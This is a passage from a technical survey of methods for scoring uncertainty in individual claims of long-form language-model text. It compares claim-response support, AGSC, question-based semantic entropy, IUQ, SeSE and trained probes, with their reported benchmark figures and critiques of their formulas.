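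One argument for counting silence against a claim is that a model tends to mention what it knows well, so a claim that appears in only one sample of ten may have little basis. Invented details, such as an award, also often appear in only one sample, so no other sample contradicts them. Jiang and colleagues' results fit this argument, since simple support counts every silence as a failure and still reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.85 on the biographies and PopQA texts. SelfCheckGPT's yes-or-no version, in which a silent sample should produce a "no", also did better than its NLI version. But the two versions differ in the judge as well as the rule, and ChatGPT may simply be the better judge.

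How much an omission tells us about a claim depends on why the model left the claim out. If the model had room for only five facts out of fifteen, the omission tells us little. If the prompt asked for awards and nine samples out of ten named none, an award in the tenth is suspect. Zhang and colleagues' prompt told the models to cover birth, education, career milestones, awards and influence, which made the biographies easier to compare than those from an open request. They also found that raising the sampling temperature helped up to a point, after which the correlation weakened, probably because too many sentences had no support in samples that covered different content.

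### Two kinds of neutral verdict

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, argue that no single rule suits all neutral verdicts, because some come from irrelevant sentences and others from sentences that mix supported and unsupported claims. They found that 40% to 70% of sentences received a mostly neutral verdict, so how a method treats these sentences matters a great deal.

Their program takes one answer and compares each of its sentences with four other answers. It averages the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral over the four. If neutral is not the largest average, the program scores the sentence as LUQ does. If neutral is the largest, it computes the gap between the other two:

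$$\Delta = |\bar{p}_e - \bar{p}_c|$$

If the gap is at most 0.1, the program treats the sentence as irrelevant and leaves it out. Otherwise, it treats the sentence as ambiguous, splits it into claims and scores each one. In one example, a sentence names Darren Aronofsky as the director of *Black Swan* and one of its writers, while another answer lists the writers without him. The program splits that sentence but skips a closing remark about the film being a dark exploration of the pursuit of perfection.

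The test covered 380 prompts from LongFact, which spans 38 topics, and biographies of 500 people. The table gives correlations with FActScore's measure of accuracy.

| Test set | Model | LUQ | LUQ-Pair | LUQ-Atomic | AGSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | GPT-4.1-mini | −0.55 | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.71 |
| Biographies | Qwen2.5-32B | −0.33 | −0.41 | −0.52 | −0.65 |
| Biographies | Llama-3-70B | −0.32 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.34 |
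| LongFact | GPT-4.1-mini | −0.20 | −0.32 | −0.33 | −0.37 |
| LongFact | Qwen2.5-32B | −0.18 | −0.29 | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| LongFact | Llama-3-70B | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

AGSC did best or nearly best in every row, and took about 60% less time than LUQ-Atomic because it split fewer sentences. But its lead was large only on biographies from two of the models, and on LongFact even the best correlation was weak. The older methods also did worse than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where LUQ's correlation was never weaker than 0.60 and both of its variants always did better than LUQ itself. The figures from that experiment are therefore a poor guide to other models and subjects.

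Luo and colleagues also tried other ways of treating the neutral sentences with GPT-4.1-mini. On biographies, giving these sentences a fixed uncertainty of 0.5 instead of skipping them weakened the correlation from −0.71 to −0.54, and switching off the whole procedure weakened it to −0.51. On LongFact, switching it off weakened the correlation less, from −0.37 to −0.29, and left the rank correlation unchanged. Prompts that specified what a biography should cover generally gave stronger correlations than open ones, as one would expect if unplanned differences in content cause much of the problem.

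AGSC also groups sentences by theme and gives each theme a weight, W<sub>k</sub>, to limit the influence of minor topics. The weight is the sum of the sentences' degrees of membership γ<sub>h,k</sub> in theme k, and each sentence's memberships add up to 1. With U(h) for the uncertainty of sentence or claim h, and n for the number of them, the published formulas give

$$\sum_k \frac{W_k}{\sum_j W_j}\cdot\frac{1}{W_k}\sum_h \gamma_{h,k}\,U(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_h U(h)$$

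The weights cancel, leaving the plain average. Yet removing the themes reportedly weakened the correlation on LongFact from −0.37 to −0.20, so the program must differ from the formulas.

The gap can be a misleading measure of relevance. Suppose that one of the four other answers supports a claim, one contradicts it and two don't mention it. Neutral has the largest average, 0.5, so the gap is zero and the program discards the claim as irrelevant, even though the samples disagree about it. It also discards the invented prize, because no other answer mentions it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may skip false content and attribute this to mistakes by the NLI model, but the model makes no mistake in either of these cases.

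By Luo and colleagues' figures, the program splits roughly 30% to 50% of the neutral sentences and skips the rest, so between a fifth and a half of all sentences receive no score. Skipping sentences harms a search for particular errors more than it harms an average over a whole answer.

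## Turning each claim into questions and sampling short answers

Claim-response scoring has no evidence about a claim when the other samples do not mention its subject. To get that evidence, *question-based scoring* turns the claim into questions, has the model that wrote the text answer each one several times, and scores the claim by how far the short answers agree. In the invented biography, no other sample mentioned the prize of 1931, but every answer to a direct question about the woman's awards addresses the subject.

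A question fixes the topic before the model answers. Farquhar and colleagues rejected the simpler method of having the model rewrite each sentence from the point where it begins. As described earlier, the topic can change between versions, so one might describe the person's family and the next their profession.

### From a paragraph to a score for each claim

The full procedure has five steps.

1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph, each as a separate sentence.
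2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer. It sees the claim and the text that comes before it.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt contains the text so far and says that the next sentence should answer the question.
4. For each question, the program clusters the three answers together with the original claim and computes the discrete semantic entropy.
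5. The average of the six entropies is the claim's score.

The six questions come from running one prompt twice, asking for three questions each time. Asking for several at once makes them more varied, and the second run picks up aspects of the claim that the first missed. The prompt forbids including specific facts from the claim in the questions, because they would give the answer away, and discourages yes-or-no questions.

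*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives less careful guidance on this point. It also advises splitting a long text into facts and computing semantic entropy for each, but suggests prompting the model to verify the fact. In its example, four responses confirm that a bank's profit rose and one denies it, which gives an entropy of 0.50. The entropy would be zero whether all five responses confirmed the rise or all five denied it.

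Farquhar and colleagues include the original claim in the clustering partly because the score has to depend on what the text stated. Including the claim also helps to expose misunderstood questions. If the model misinterprets a question and gives the same irrelevant answer three times, the answers alone have an entropy of zero, but adding the claim creates a second cluster and raises the entropy to 0.56.

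Refusals need a separate rule. GPT-4 often replied that the information was not available, which the open models in the experiments on single sentences rarely did. Three such replies would form one cluster and give a fairly low entropy, even though they indicate that the model lacks the information. The program therefore sets the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers contain "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". This rule misses refusals that are worded differently.

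With four texts per question, the maximum is ln 4, or 1.39, and only five values are possible.

| Cluster sizes | Entropy | How the three answers can relate to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | all agree with it |
| 3, 1 | 0.56 | two agree with it, or none does and all three agree with each other |
| 2, 2 | 0.69 | one agrees with it, and the other two agree with each other |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 | one agrees with it and the others differ, or none does and two agree with each other |
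| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 | none agrees with it or with another answer |

The second row shows a weakness of using entropy here. Entropy measures the spread of the four texts regardless of which one is the claim, so a claim that two of three answers support gets the same score as a claim that all three contradict in the same way. When the one answer that supported the claim joins the two that opposed it, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.56, although the case against the claim is stronger. The share of answers that support the claim, by contrast, would fall from a third to zero.

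Four texts are also a small sample. If the model has two equally likely answers to a question, all four texts agree one time in eight, and the estimated entropy is then zero. McCabe and colleagues found an underestimate at ordinary sample sizes, and it is probably larger with four. Averaging over six questions makes up for some of this if several of them test the same doubtful point.

### Why short answers can be clustered again

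A short answer usually makes one claim, so two answers need to agree on only one point to match. At an agreement rate of 0.9 per claim, 90% of pairs match, compared with 0.5% when each answer makes 50 claims. Short answers are also the input that the entailment judge handles best. Farquhar and colleagues used DeBERTa for this step, with the looser entailment rule described earlier, because it gave a higher AUROC on their training data than the other judges they tried. This did not surprise them, given how short the texts are.

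The question also removes most of the entropy that comes from choosing which content to include. In the chain rule H(C) = H(S) + H(V | S), a specific question fixes the selection S, so H(S) is close to zero and the answers vary only in what they state.

Clustering whole biographies gave both models 2.30, but asking about each claim separately distinguishes them. The model that has learned fifteen facts about a scientist gives the same answer each time someone asks about one of them, so each of its claims scores zero. The model that invents its details, with ten equally likely versions of each, averages 1.19 per question if its short answers vary as much as its biographies do.

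### Questions that miss the doubtful part

The results depend on which questions are asked. The invented biography said that the woman was born in Lille, but she was born in Lyon. Suppose the model is uncertain about which of the two cities is right but not about the country. The table shows the results of testing the false claim with two questions, and a true claim from the same biography with a vague one.

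| Claim | Question | Three answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Lille (false) | In which city was she born? | Lyon, Lyon, Lille | 0.69 |
| Born in Lille (false) | In which country was she born? | France, France, France | 0 |
| Studied in Vienna (true) | What did she do after leaving school? | taught piano, moved to Paris, joined an orchestra | 1.39 |

The false claim entails the correct answer to the second question, so all four texts form one cluster. If only one of the six questions asks about the city and the other five resemble the second, the false claim's score is 0.69/6 = 0.12. If three asked about the city, the score would be 0.35.

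The third question causes the opposite error because it has many true answers, like the request for a piece by Beethoven. If two of the six questions are like this, the true claim scores 0.46 even when the answers to the other four all agree. The program would then rank the true claim as more doubtful than the false one.

Using the highest of the six entropies instead of the average would flag the claim about Lille, but a single vague question would then be enough to get a true claim flagged.

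Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of errors in the procedure is the difficulty of writing questions. Their questions were sometimes poorly targeted or missed obvious aspects of a claim. Some of this difficulty is inherent in the task. A question that mentions 1931 and a prize reveals most of the claim and presupposes that there was a prize, but one that reveals nothing can be so open that the answers vary widely. The best question asks about the one detail that might be wrong, but the program has to write it before that detail has been identified.

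### The biography experiment and its cost

The test set, FactualBio, consists of 21 biographies (442 ± 122 characters) that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote. Farquhar and colleagues drew the people at random from a collection of Wikipedia biographies and chose those who were notable enough for an article but had little other coverage. GPT-4 extracted 150 claims, and the researchers agreed with how it divided the text in every case. They labelled each claim by hand and found that 45 (30%) were wrong.

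They compared the score with two other methods. The simpler one shows the model the text so far and the claim, then asks whether the claim is likely to be true. The other is a version of P(True), which asks the model to judge an answer after showing it some alternatives. It uses the same kind of questions and regenerated answers as semantic entropy, lists those answers as brainstormed ideas, and asks ten times whether the original answer is true. The share of "yes" replies is the confidence.

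Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than both. It also left the most accurate set of claims when the researchers discarded up to a fifth of the claims, starting with the most doubtful. Beyond that, P(True) was slightly ahead. A fifth of the 150 claims is 30, fewer than the 45 that were wrong, so someone who wanted to remove most of the errors would reach the range where P(True) did better.

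P(True) used the same regenerated answers, so asking questions alone cannot explain the advantage over it. The advantage must come from measuring the spread of the answers instead of having the model judge them. Its size is uncertain because there are only 150 claims. At an AUROC of 0.75, for example, 45 wrong and 105 right claims give a standard error of about 0.05, and more if claims about one person tend to be right or wrong together. The biographies are also short, all come from the same model, and all concern little-known people.

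Each biography has about seven claims, and each claim needs 6 × 3 = 18 answers, so scoring one paragraph takes about 129 sampled answers. It also takes about 14 prompts to write the questions and one to extract the claims. Ordinary semantic entropy takes much less compute because it needs only ten samples, even if each is a full paragraph. The sampled answers here are only a few words long, but every prompt has to include the text so far, and a text with 50 claims would need 900 answers.

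Better statistics could reduce the number of samples needed. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) estimate semantic entropy with a Bayesian method that draws more samples for harder inputs. They report matching the AUROC of the original method with 59% of its samples. With only three answers per question, there are few samples left to cut, so asking fewer questions would probably save more, for instance by stopping early on a claim when the first few questions all produce agreement. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues instead predict errors from the model's internal states while it writes a single answer, because they consider drawing many samples infeasible as models and outputs grow.

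### Scoring the claim or a fresh answer

Once a program has a question for a claim, it can apply almost any uncertainty score designed for short answers. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2025) compares three ways of doing this, using 19 such scores. Each score takes a query and a response, and the three ways differ in what they supply for these two inputs.

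- The *naive* way uses the original request, such as "Who is George Orwell?", as the query and the claim as the response.
- *Question generation* writes a question that the claim answers, and uses that question as the query and the claim as the response.
- *Question–answer generation* writes the same kind of question but lets the model answer it afresh. If the new answer means the same as the claim, the claim gets the new answer's uncertainty. Otherwise it gets a very high one.

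They tested two models, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 biography requests from FActScore and 50 requests on other subjects from LongFact. GPT-4o-mini divided the texts into claims and then divided each claim again, because the first pass often left several facts in one sentence. Farquhar and colleagues had found no problems with a single pass on their shorter texts. An automatic fact-checker that uses web searches labeled the claims, and they used the prediction rejection ratio as the measure.

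Fresh answers generally worked best and the naive method worst. Asking five questions per claim was better than asking one, with few exceptions. Averaging the five results was the best way to combine them overall, although taking the maximum sometimes worked better when the model answered afresh. The scores did better on biographies than on LongFact, but clearly worse on both than on ordinary trivia questions.

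The naive way must fail for semantic entropy because, as Bakman and colleagues note, semantic entropy scores a query and doesn't depend on the particular response. If the query is the original request, every claim in a biography gets the same score, computed by clustering whole biographies. Using a question as the query gives different claims different scores, but a claim's score still doesn't depend on its content. For example, if the text gives Lille and the model answers "Lyon" every time, question generation gives the claim an entropy of zero, whereas the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues gives it 0.56 and question–answer generation rates it as highly uncertain.

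The check against the claim may account for much of the success of fresh answers. Bakman and colleagues write the penalty for a mismatch as infinity. One mismatch among five questions would then make the average infinite, so the program presumably uses some large number instead. If so, the average depends mainly on how many of the five answers fail to match the claim, and the uncertainty score only affects the ranking of claims with the same number of mismatches. Counting mismatches is close to claim-response scoring, with short answers in place of long ones.

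Flagging doubtful claims also requires choosing a cut-off. Bakman and colleagues tested cut-offs on short questions, the form that question-based scoring gives to every claim. They chose cut-offs to catch a given share of the wrong answers on one dataset, then measured the share caught on another. For semantic entropy with Llama-3-8B, the average gap between the two shares was 0.035 when both datasets contained trivia questions and 0.073 when the cut-offs came from mathematics problems. For P(True), the gap grew from 0.035 to 0.255, so cut-offs for semantic entropy seem to carry over better to new material.

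### Doubt in writing and doubt under questioning

Question-based scoring assumes that a model is as unsure when it answers a direct question as it was when it wrote the passage. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a case where this did not hold. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B write five biographies of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. One called him an Irish architect and described a firm he had founded, a tower he had designed and two awards. All 11 of its claims were false. Three of the five biographies supported the claim that he was an architect. Asked for his profession in a separate session, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

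Fan and colleagues explain this by noting that each new word a model writes depends on the words before it, so a long text rarely contradicts itself. Once the model has written that Byrne was an architect, it has to continue with buildings and prizes to stay coherent.

This difference helps find errors, because asking the question reveals doubt that does not appear in the biography. With the original claim included, the answers about his profession form two clusters of two, with an entropy of 0.69. But two of the five biographies did not support "architect", so comparing them would also have raised some doubt. One case cannot show how often direct questions reveal more doubt than comparing the biographies does.

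The same example shows that uncertainty on one question may not carry over to the next. The model's answers about Byrne's profession showed uncertainty about whether he was an architect. But when Fan and colleagues asked which award he had received, all three answers assumed he was one and named a medal for architecture. Semantic entropy would still flag the award, because the three answers named two different medals and the biography named another prize, which gives an entropy of 1.04. If all four texts had named the same medal, nothing in them would have pointed to the false premise.

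The scores therefore depend on whether the model sees the earlier text when it answers. Farquhar and colleagues include it, so their score measures the model's uncertainty about a claim given the preceding text. If the passage has already called Byrne an architect, the model may answer later questions consistently with that, and false claims that follow from it can get low scores. Fan and colleagues leave the passage out. This removes its influence, but the model may then misread a question that relied on the passage or answer about another person with the same name, so its answers can vary even when the claim is true.

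### Letting one claim affect the next

Fan and colleagues' Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (IUQ) combines direct questions with support from other samples, and also counts doubt about one claim against the claims after it. The model writes up to three questions per claim and answers each one, three times in the main experiments. The same model then estimates what percentage of the answers' content contradicts the claim or any claim before it. A claim's *faithfulness* F is 1 minus the average contradiction over its questions. For the claim that Byrne was an architect, the three answers had contradictions of 0.5, 1 and 1, so F was 0.17. The model gave the 0.5 to the answer "He is an architect", which contradicts nothing, so it can misjudge its own answers.

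The weight of the i-th claim adds up its own unfaithfulness and that of all the earlier claims:

$$W(c_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{i}\bigl(1 - F(c_j)\bigr)\,e^{-\lambda(i-j)}$$

The positive constant λ determines how quickly an earlier claim's influence fades with distance. In the biography of Byrne, one of the awards is the ninth claim and has a faithfulness of 0.72, so its own contribution is 0.28. With λ = 1, the earlier claims raise its weight to 0.64. Nearly all of the increase comes from the two claims just before it, while the false profession at the start adds only 0.0003. A smaller λ would increase the first claim's influence, but also that of every other early claim. The formula uses only distance in the text and doesn't account for which claims depend on which.

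In the published score, uncertainty is this weight multiplied by S, the share of sampled biographies that support the claim. The program cannot work this way, because a claim without any support would then have an uncertainty of zero. Presumably a high weight lowers the confidence that support provides, as the discussion of the Byrne example implies.

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 people from FActScore and 50 subjects from LongFact, with five long answers for each. The table gives the AUROC on single claims, averaged over the models. The method in the first column uses only the token probabilities of the short answers.

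| Test set | Entropy of the short answers' wording | Simple support | Closeness | IUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 0.705 | 0.833 | 0.841 | 0.864 |
| LongFact | 0.600 | 0.723 | 0.714 | 0.740 |

IUQ beat simple support for every model, by about 0.03 on average for biographies and 0.02 for LongFact. Fan and colleagues did not compute semantic entropy for the short answers, so the low figures in the first column are not evidence against it. Their prompt asked for a full sentence, and without clustering, every difference in wording adds to the entropy.

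Most of the gain comes from the questions rather than the links between claims. Across the four models on which Fan and colleagues tried both, simple support had a mean AUROC of 0.825 on biographies. Using each claim's own faithfulness raised it to 0.849, and letting doubt spread to later claims raised it to 0.856. Almost all of that last increase came from one model, Gemma 3. When doubt accumulated without fading, mean AUROC fell to 0.812, below simple support, probably because every claim late in a text then looks doubtful.

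To test whether it matters that the claims come earlier, they also checked the answers against the claims that come after the one being tested. This kept a little under half of the improvement over simple support. They conclude that the direction is essential, because a model invents details to fit what it has already written. But the normal check includes the tested claim along with the earlier ones, while the reversed check leaves it out. An answer that contradicts only the tested claim would lower faithfulness in the normal check but not in the reversed one, which could explain the difference even if direction had no effect. A fairer comparison would include the tested claim in both checks.

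GPT-4o labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia passages, and such labels can be wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports a small test on biographies in which a different model marked 20 claims as contradicted by Wikipedia. The researchers checked these claims by hand and changed 15 of the labels to "supported" or "insufficient evidence". That test used a different judge and procedure from IUQ, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in AUROC are hard to interpret if the labels contain many errors.

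The questions also add a lot of computation. For GPT-4o on FActScore, an answer had about 20 claims and needed about 133 short answers, nearly as many as Farquhar and colleagues needed for one of their much shorter biographies. Fan and colleagues report that the method uses 47% more tokens than the graph method. Their baseline includes the tokens spent checking claims against Wikipedia, which is part of the evaluation, not the method. Without those tokens, the questions, answers and contradiction checks add about 81%.

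A program can remove an error before the model builds on it, instead of discounting later claims. In *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, Li, Channing and colleagues (2026) check each segment of a text as the model writes it, using a form of semantic uncertainty that they adapted to long texts. The model rewrites any segment that fails until it passes. They report that this method leads to far fewer false statements and that the texts are at least as informative as before.

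## What claim-level scoring gains and what errors it adds

Scoring claims takes more steps than clustering whole answers. A program has to extract the claims, score each one, and often turn the scores into a decision about the whole answer, and each step can introduce errors. Bouchard and colleagues tested whether the extra work helps by running claim-response scoring, graph scores, question-based scoring and whole-answer semantic entropy on the same outputs.

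### Simple support and more elaborate scores

They asked five models for 500 short biographies and for facts about 400 other subjects. They built the set of 400, FactScore-STEM-Geo, themselves. It covers 100 each of chemical elements, scientific laws, human nerves and mountains, chosen for their long Wikipedia articles. For every request, each model wrote one answer to be checked and ten more samples. The answers averaged 80 to 156 words and 22 to 32 claims, shorter than the biographies on which Zhang and colleagues tested LUQ.

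Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and labelled each claim by comparing it with the subject's Wikipedia article. A DeBERTa model judged entailment. The table gives the share of claims labelled as correct and the AUROC of the best version of each method.

| Test set | Model | Claims right | Claim-response | Graph | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.654 |
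| Biographies | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.644 |
| Biographies | GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.623 |
| Biographies | GPT-4o | 79% | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.618 |
| Biographies | Llama 4 Maverick | 69% | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.634 |
| STEM-Geo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.590 |
| STEM-Geo | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.557 |
| STEM-Geo | GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.582 |
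| STEM-Geo | GPT-4o | 74% | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.555 |
| STEM-Geo | Llama 4 Maverick | 73% | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.578 |

The best graph score beats claim-response scoring in eight of the ten rows, but always by less than 0.01. The selection also slightly favoured the graph, since the researchers tried five graph scores and only three versions of claim-response scoring. Claim-response scoring had the highest area under the precision–recall curve in all ten cases. These results don't justify the graph's extra computation, which includes about 750 entailment judgements per request instead of 250, and using a language model to extract claims from every sample and merge the duplicates.

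Both methods do clearly worse on STEM-Geo than on the biography set. One likely reason is that the people in the biography set range from famous to obscure, so a method can score well, as with LUQ, just by identifying the people about whom the model has little information. The subjects in STEM-Geo are all well documented, so this shortcut helps less. Performance at finding the one false claim in an otherwise sound text will probably be closer to the STEM-Geo figures.

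Claim-response scoring needs only a few samples. Going from one sample to three raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, and going beyond five usually added less than 0.01.

Bouchard and colleagues also scored whole sentences, which averaged about five claims each. The best sentence score had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.72, lower than the best claim score in every case. A sentence counted as wrong if any part lacked support, so only 35% to 58% of sentences were right. A sentence with four well-supported claims and one invented one is also hard to rate with a single score. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers removed subjective claims but kept all the sentences.

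### Support as a probability

Claims with a support score of 0.8 may be right more or less than 80% of the time. *Expected calibration error* measures this mismatch by grouping claims by score and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and the share of its claims that are right. For support based on entailment, the error was 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on STEM-Geo. Closeness, the graph score that Jiang and colleagues favoured, was in a similar range. Three other graph scores had errors of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, because their values are tiny and were never meant as probabilities. Low calibration error does not prove that a score is useful, since a program that gave every claim the overall accuracy as its score would be perfectly calibrated but unable to rank claims.

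An operator who wants to flag claims needs a cut-off, and Bouchard and colleagues tested whether a cut-off chosen on one dataset works on another. They used the F1 score for accepting right claims, with answers from Llama 4 Maverick. For entailment, a cut-off tuned on biographies scored 0.840 on biographies, and one tuned on STEM-Geo scored 0.812. They conclude that cut-offs transfer well, but the small gaps show little about transfer. Accepting every claim would score 0.81 on biographies, where 69% of the claims were right, and 0.85 on STEM-Geo, about the same as the best tuned cut-off there. The F1 score is a poor measure when most claims are right and the purpose is to find the wrong ones.

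### What to do with silence

Claim-response scoring needs a rule for samples that neither support nor contradict a claim, and the three rules described earlier ranked in a consistent order. The figures here are mean AUROCs over the five models.

| Rule | Biographies | STEM-Geo |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts against the claim | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| The program drops neutral verdicts | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Only contradictions count | 0.69 | 0.64 |

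In all ten combinations of model and test set, scoring worked best when samples that didn't mention a claim counted against it. This supports the argument that a claim found in only a few samples often has little basis.

However, the labels may exaggerate the advantage. The grading prompt requires the model to answer "no" when the Wikipedia article does not contain the claim, even if nothing contradicts it. A true but obscure fact is likely to be missing from both the article and the other samples. The grader then labels it wrong and the rule marks it doubtful, so the label and the rule agree for reasons unrelated to truth. Bouchard and colleagues checked the grader by having GPT-4o regrade samples of 400 claims per model, and the two graders agreed on 89% to 92% of them. This does not address the problem, because both graders followed the same standard. A test on claims that people had labelled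 true, false or unconfirmed could show how much of the advantage remains.

### Whole answers and claims on the same outputs

The same experiment allows a direct comparison with clustering. Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores in each answer and measured how well that average correlated with the share of the answer's claims that were right. They also scored whole answers with methods including semantic entropy, reversed so that a high value means confidence. The table gives the mean correlation across the five models.

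| Score | Biographies | STEM-Geo |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answers: semantic entropy | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Whole answers: graded similarity (BERTScore) | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Whole answers: absence of contradiction | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Claims: entailment by the samples | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Claims: absence of contradiction | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Questions: semantic entropy of short answers | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Questions: absence of contradiction | 0.51 | 0.48 |

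On both test sets, averaged claim support predicted an answer's accuracy better than whole-answer semantic entropy did for every model. This result and the experiment by Zhang and colleagues are the clearest evidence that clustering whole answers loses information that the samples contain.

Saturation is harder to establish as the cause of the loss because the paper gives no cluster counts. It does report how many distinct claims the samples made in total. GPT-4o's biographies had about 24 claims each, and a full set of samples had 2.7 times as many distinct claims, or about 66. Each further sample therefore added about four new claims. Across the models and test sets, each added roughly four to six, so a perfect judge should have put nearly every answer in its own cluster, even though the answers were under a hundred words long.

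This did not happen everywhere, since the correlation for semantic entropy on biographies ranged from 0.31 to 0.47, and a constant score would have had none. Perhaps the samples about famous people repeated each other closely, and the number of new claims varied widely around the average of four. Or the entailment model may have merged answers that differed, as Zhang and colleagues suspected in their own test. The count of distinct claims may also be too high if the language model that merged duplicates missed some reworded ones.

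On STEM-Geo, the correlation for semantic entropy was within 0.05 of zero for four of the five models. Near-complete saturation would produce this result, but graded similarity, which cannot saturate, did no better. Something else must therefore make whole answers about well-documented subjects hard to compare, and content selection is the obvious candidate.

Content selection could also explain why the best rule for silence changes in this table. For single claims, counting silence against a claim worked better on both sets. For whole answers on STEM-Geo, counting only contradictions worked better, with a correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.27. An answer's average support depends on how often the samples agree and how much their choice of facts varies. In biographies, agreement and a stable choice of facts probably go together, because the model repeats the same well-known facts about familiar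 people and makes up different ones about unfamiliar people. When all the subjects are fairly familiar, variation in the choice of facts is mostly noise, and ignoring silence removes it.

### Questions that fail in one study and succeed in another

Question-based scoring did badly in this comparison, with an AUROC on single claims that never exceeded 0.654. It also needs about 175 additional texts from the model for 25 claims (one question per claim and six answers to each), compared with ten samples and one extraction for claim-response scoring. Asking the model how likely each claim was to be true did about as well as question-based scoring on biographies and better on STEM-Geo.

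Bouchard and colleagues blame the small size of the claims. Their prompt splits text very finely, and one resulting claim was that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so a question about her profession can have several correct answers that don't match. A question about whether she acted reveals the claim being checked. The full sentence listed all her professions, and a question about the complete list has one correct answer. This fits the finding that questions worked better for sentences than for claims in most of their tests.

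Unlike the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues, their version also leaves out the original claim and compares the short answers only with each other. This difference probably matters more, because a false claim gets high confidence if the model contradicts it in the same way every time.

Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, kept the claim in the comparison and found the opposite ranking. They collected texts about people and other subjects that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote without access to search, and extracted 7,407 claims. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 labelled the claims, and people decided the cases where the two disagreed. About a quarter of the claims were wrong. The table gives the AUROC for single claims, with ten samples per text.

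| Score | FActScore, DeepSeek | PopQA, DeepSeek | FActScore, Gemini | PopQA, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support by the samples | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| P(True), asked ten times | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy of short answers | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| SeSE | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The row for semantic entropy refers to the question-based procedure, so this experiment provides no evidence about clustering whole answers. It does show that the question-based procedure can work well on models released in 2025. Zhao and colleagues included the original claim among the answers, asked several questions about each claim, and used larger claims. In one printed example, a text of about a hundred words yields 13 claims, whereas Bouchard and colleagues got about 24 from biographies of that length. Any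 of these differences could account for the reversal. The most likely one is the inclusion of the original claim, and running the questions twice on the same claims, with and without the original claim among the answers, would test it.

SeSE starts from a graph of claims and samples, like the one Jiang and colleagues use. It sorts the nodes into nested groups so that describing a random walk along the links takes as few bits as possible. To score a claim, it adds up the entropy along the path from the whole graph down to that claim. Claims at the edge of the graph are supposed to score high.

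The size of SeSE's lead is hard to explain. Support by the samples should amount to counting a claim's links in the same graph, with the same judge, yet SeSE beats it by 0.20 to 0.24. Closeness never beat simple support by more than 0.05 in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, nor the best graph score by more than 0.01 in the table above. Simple support also does much worse here than in either of those studies, where it ranged from 0.67 to 0.85. The published formula adds to the doubt. With a single layer of groups it reduces to

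$$-\frac{d}{v}\log_2\frac{d}{v}$$

where d is the number of samples that support the claim and v is twice the number of links in the graph. This is zero for a claim that no sample supports, and for the small shares that occur in practice it rises with support, which is the reverse of what the method needs. Either the deeper layers change the order or the program differs from the formula. Until someone reproduces the result, simple support at 0.61 and SeSE at 0.81 are both weak grounds for choosing a method.

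### Detectors trained on labelled text

All these scores compare texts that the model writes. A detector can instead use the model's internal state, but it needs labelled examples for training. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes detectors trained to find invented names, dates, places and citations. They check *entities*, which are stretches of the original text, so the text doesn't have to be rewritten as claims. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or not.

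The simplest detector is a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations at each token and converts it into a probability. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. The probe needs no further samples and can flag an entity as the model writes it. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A version that also slightly adjusted the model's weights reached 0.90, while a form of semantic entropy adapted to long texts reached 0.71.

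That comparison measures how well each method locates errors inside an answer. A whole-answer score would give every entity in the answer the same value, so the 0.71 does not measure how well whole-answer clustering predicts an answer's overall accuracy. The probes also had an advantage beyond what they could read in the model, because the same system labelled the training and test texts. A probe could learn that system's labelling patterns as well as the facts, which semantic entropy cannot do.

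The labels contained a fair number of mistakes. A human annotator agreed with them on 84% of 50 entities. Obeso and colleagues also inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 729 (81%) of these errors and wrongly flagged about 16% of the entities they had not changed. It also counted entities with insufficient evidence as invented.

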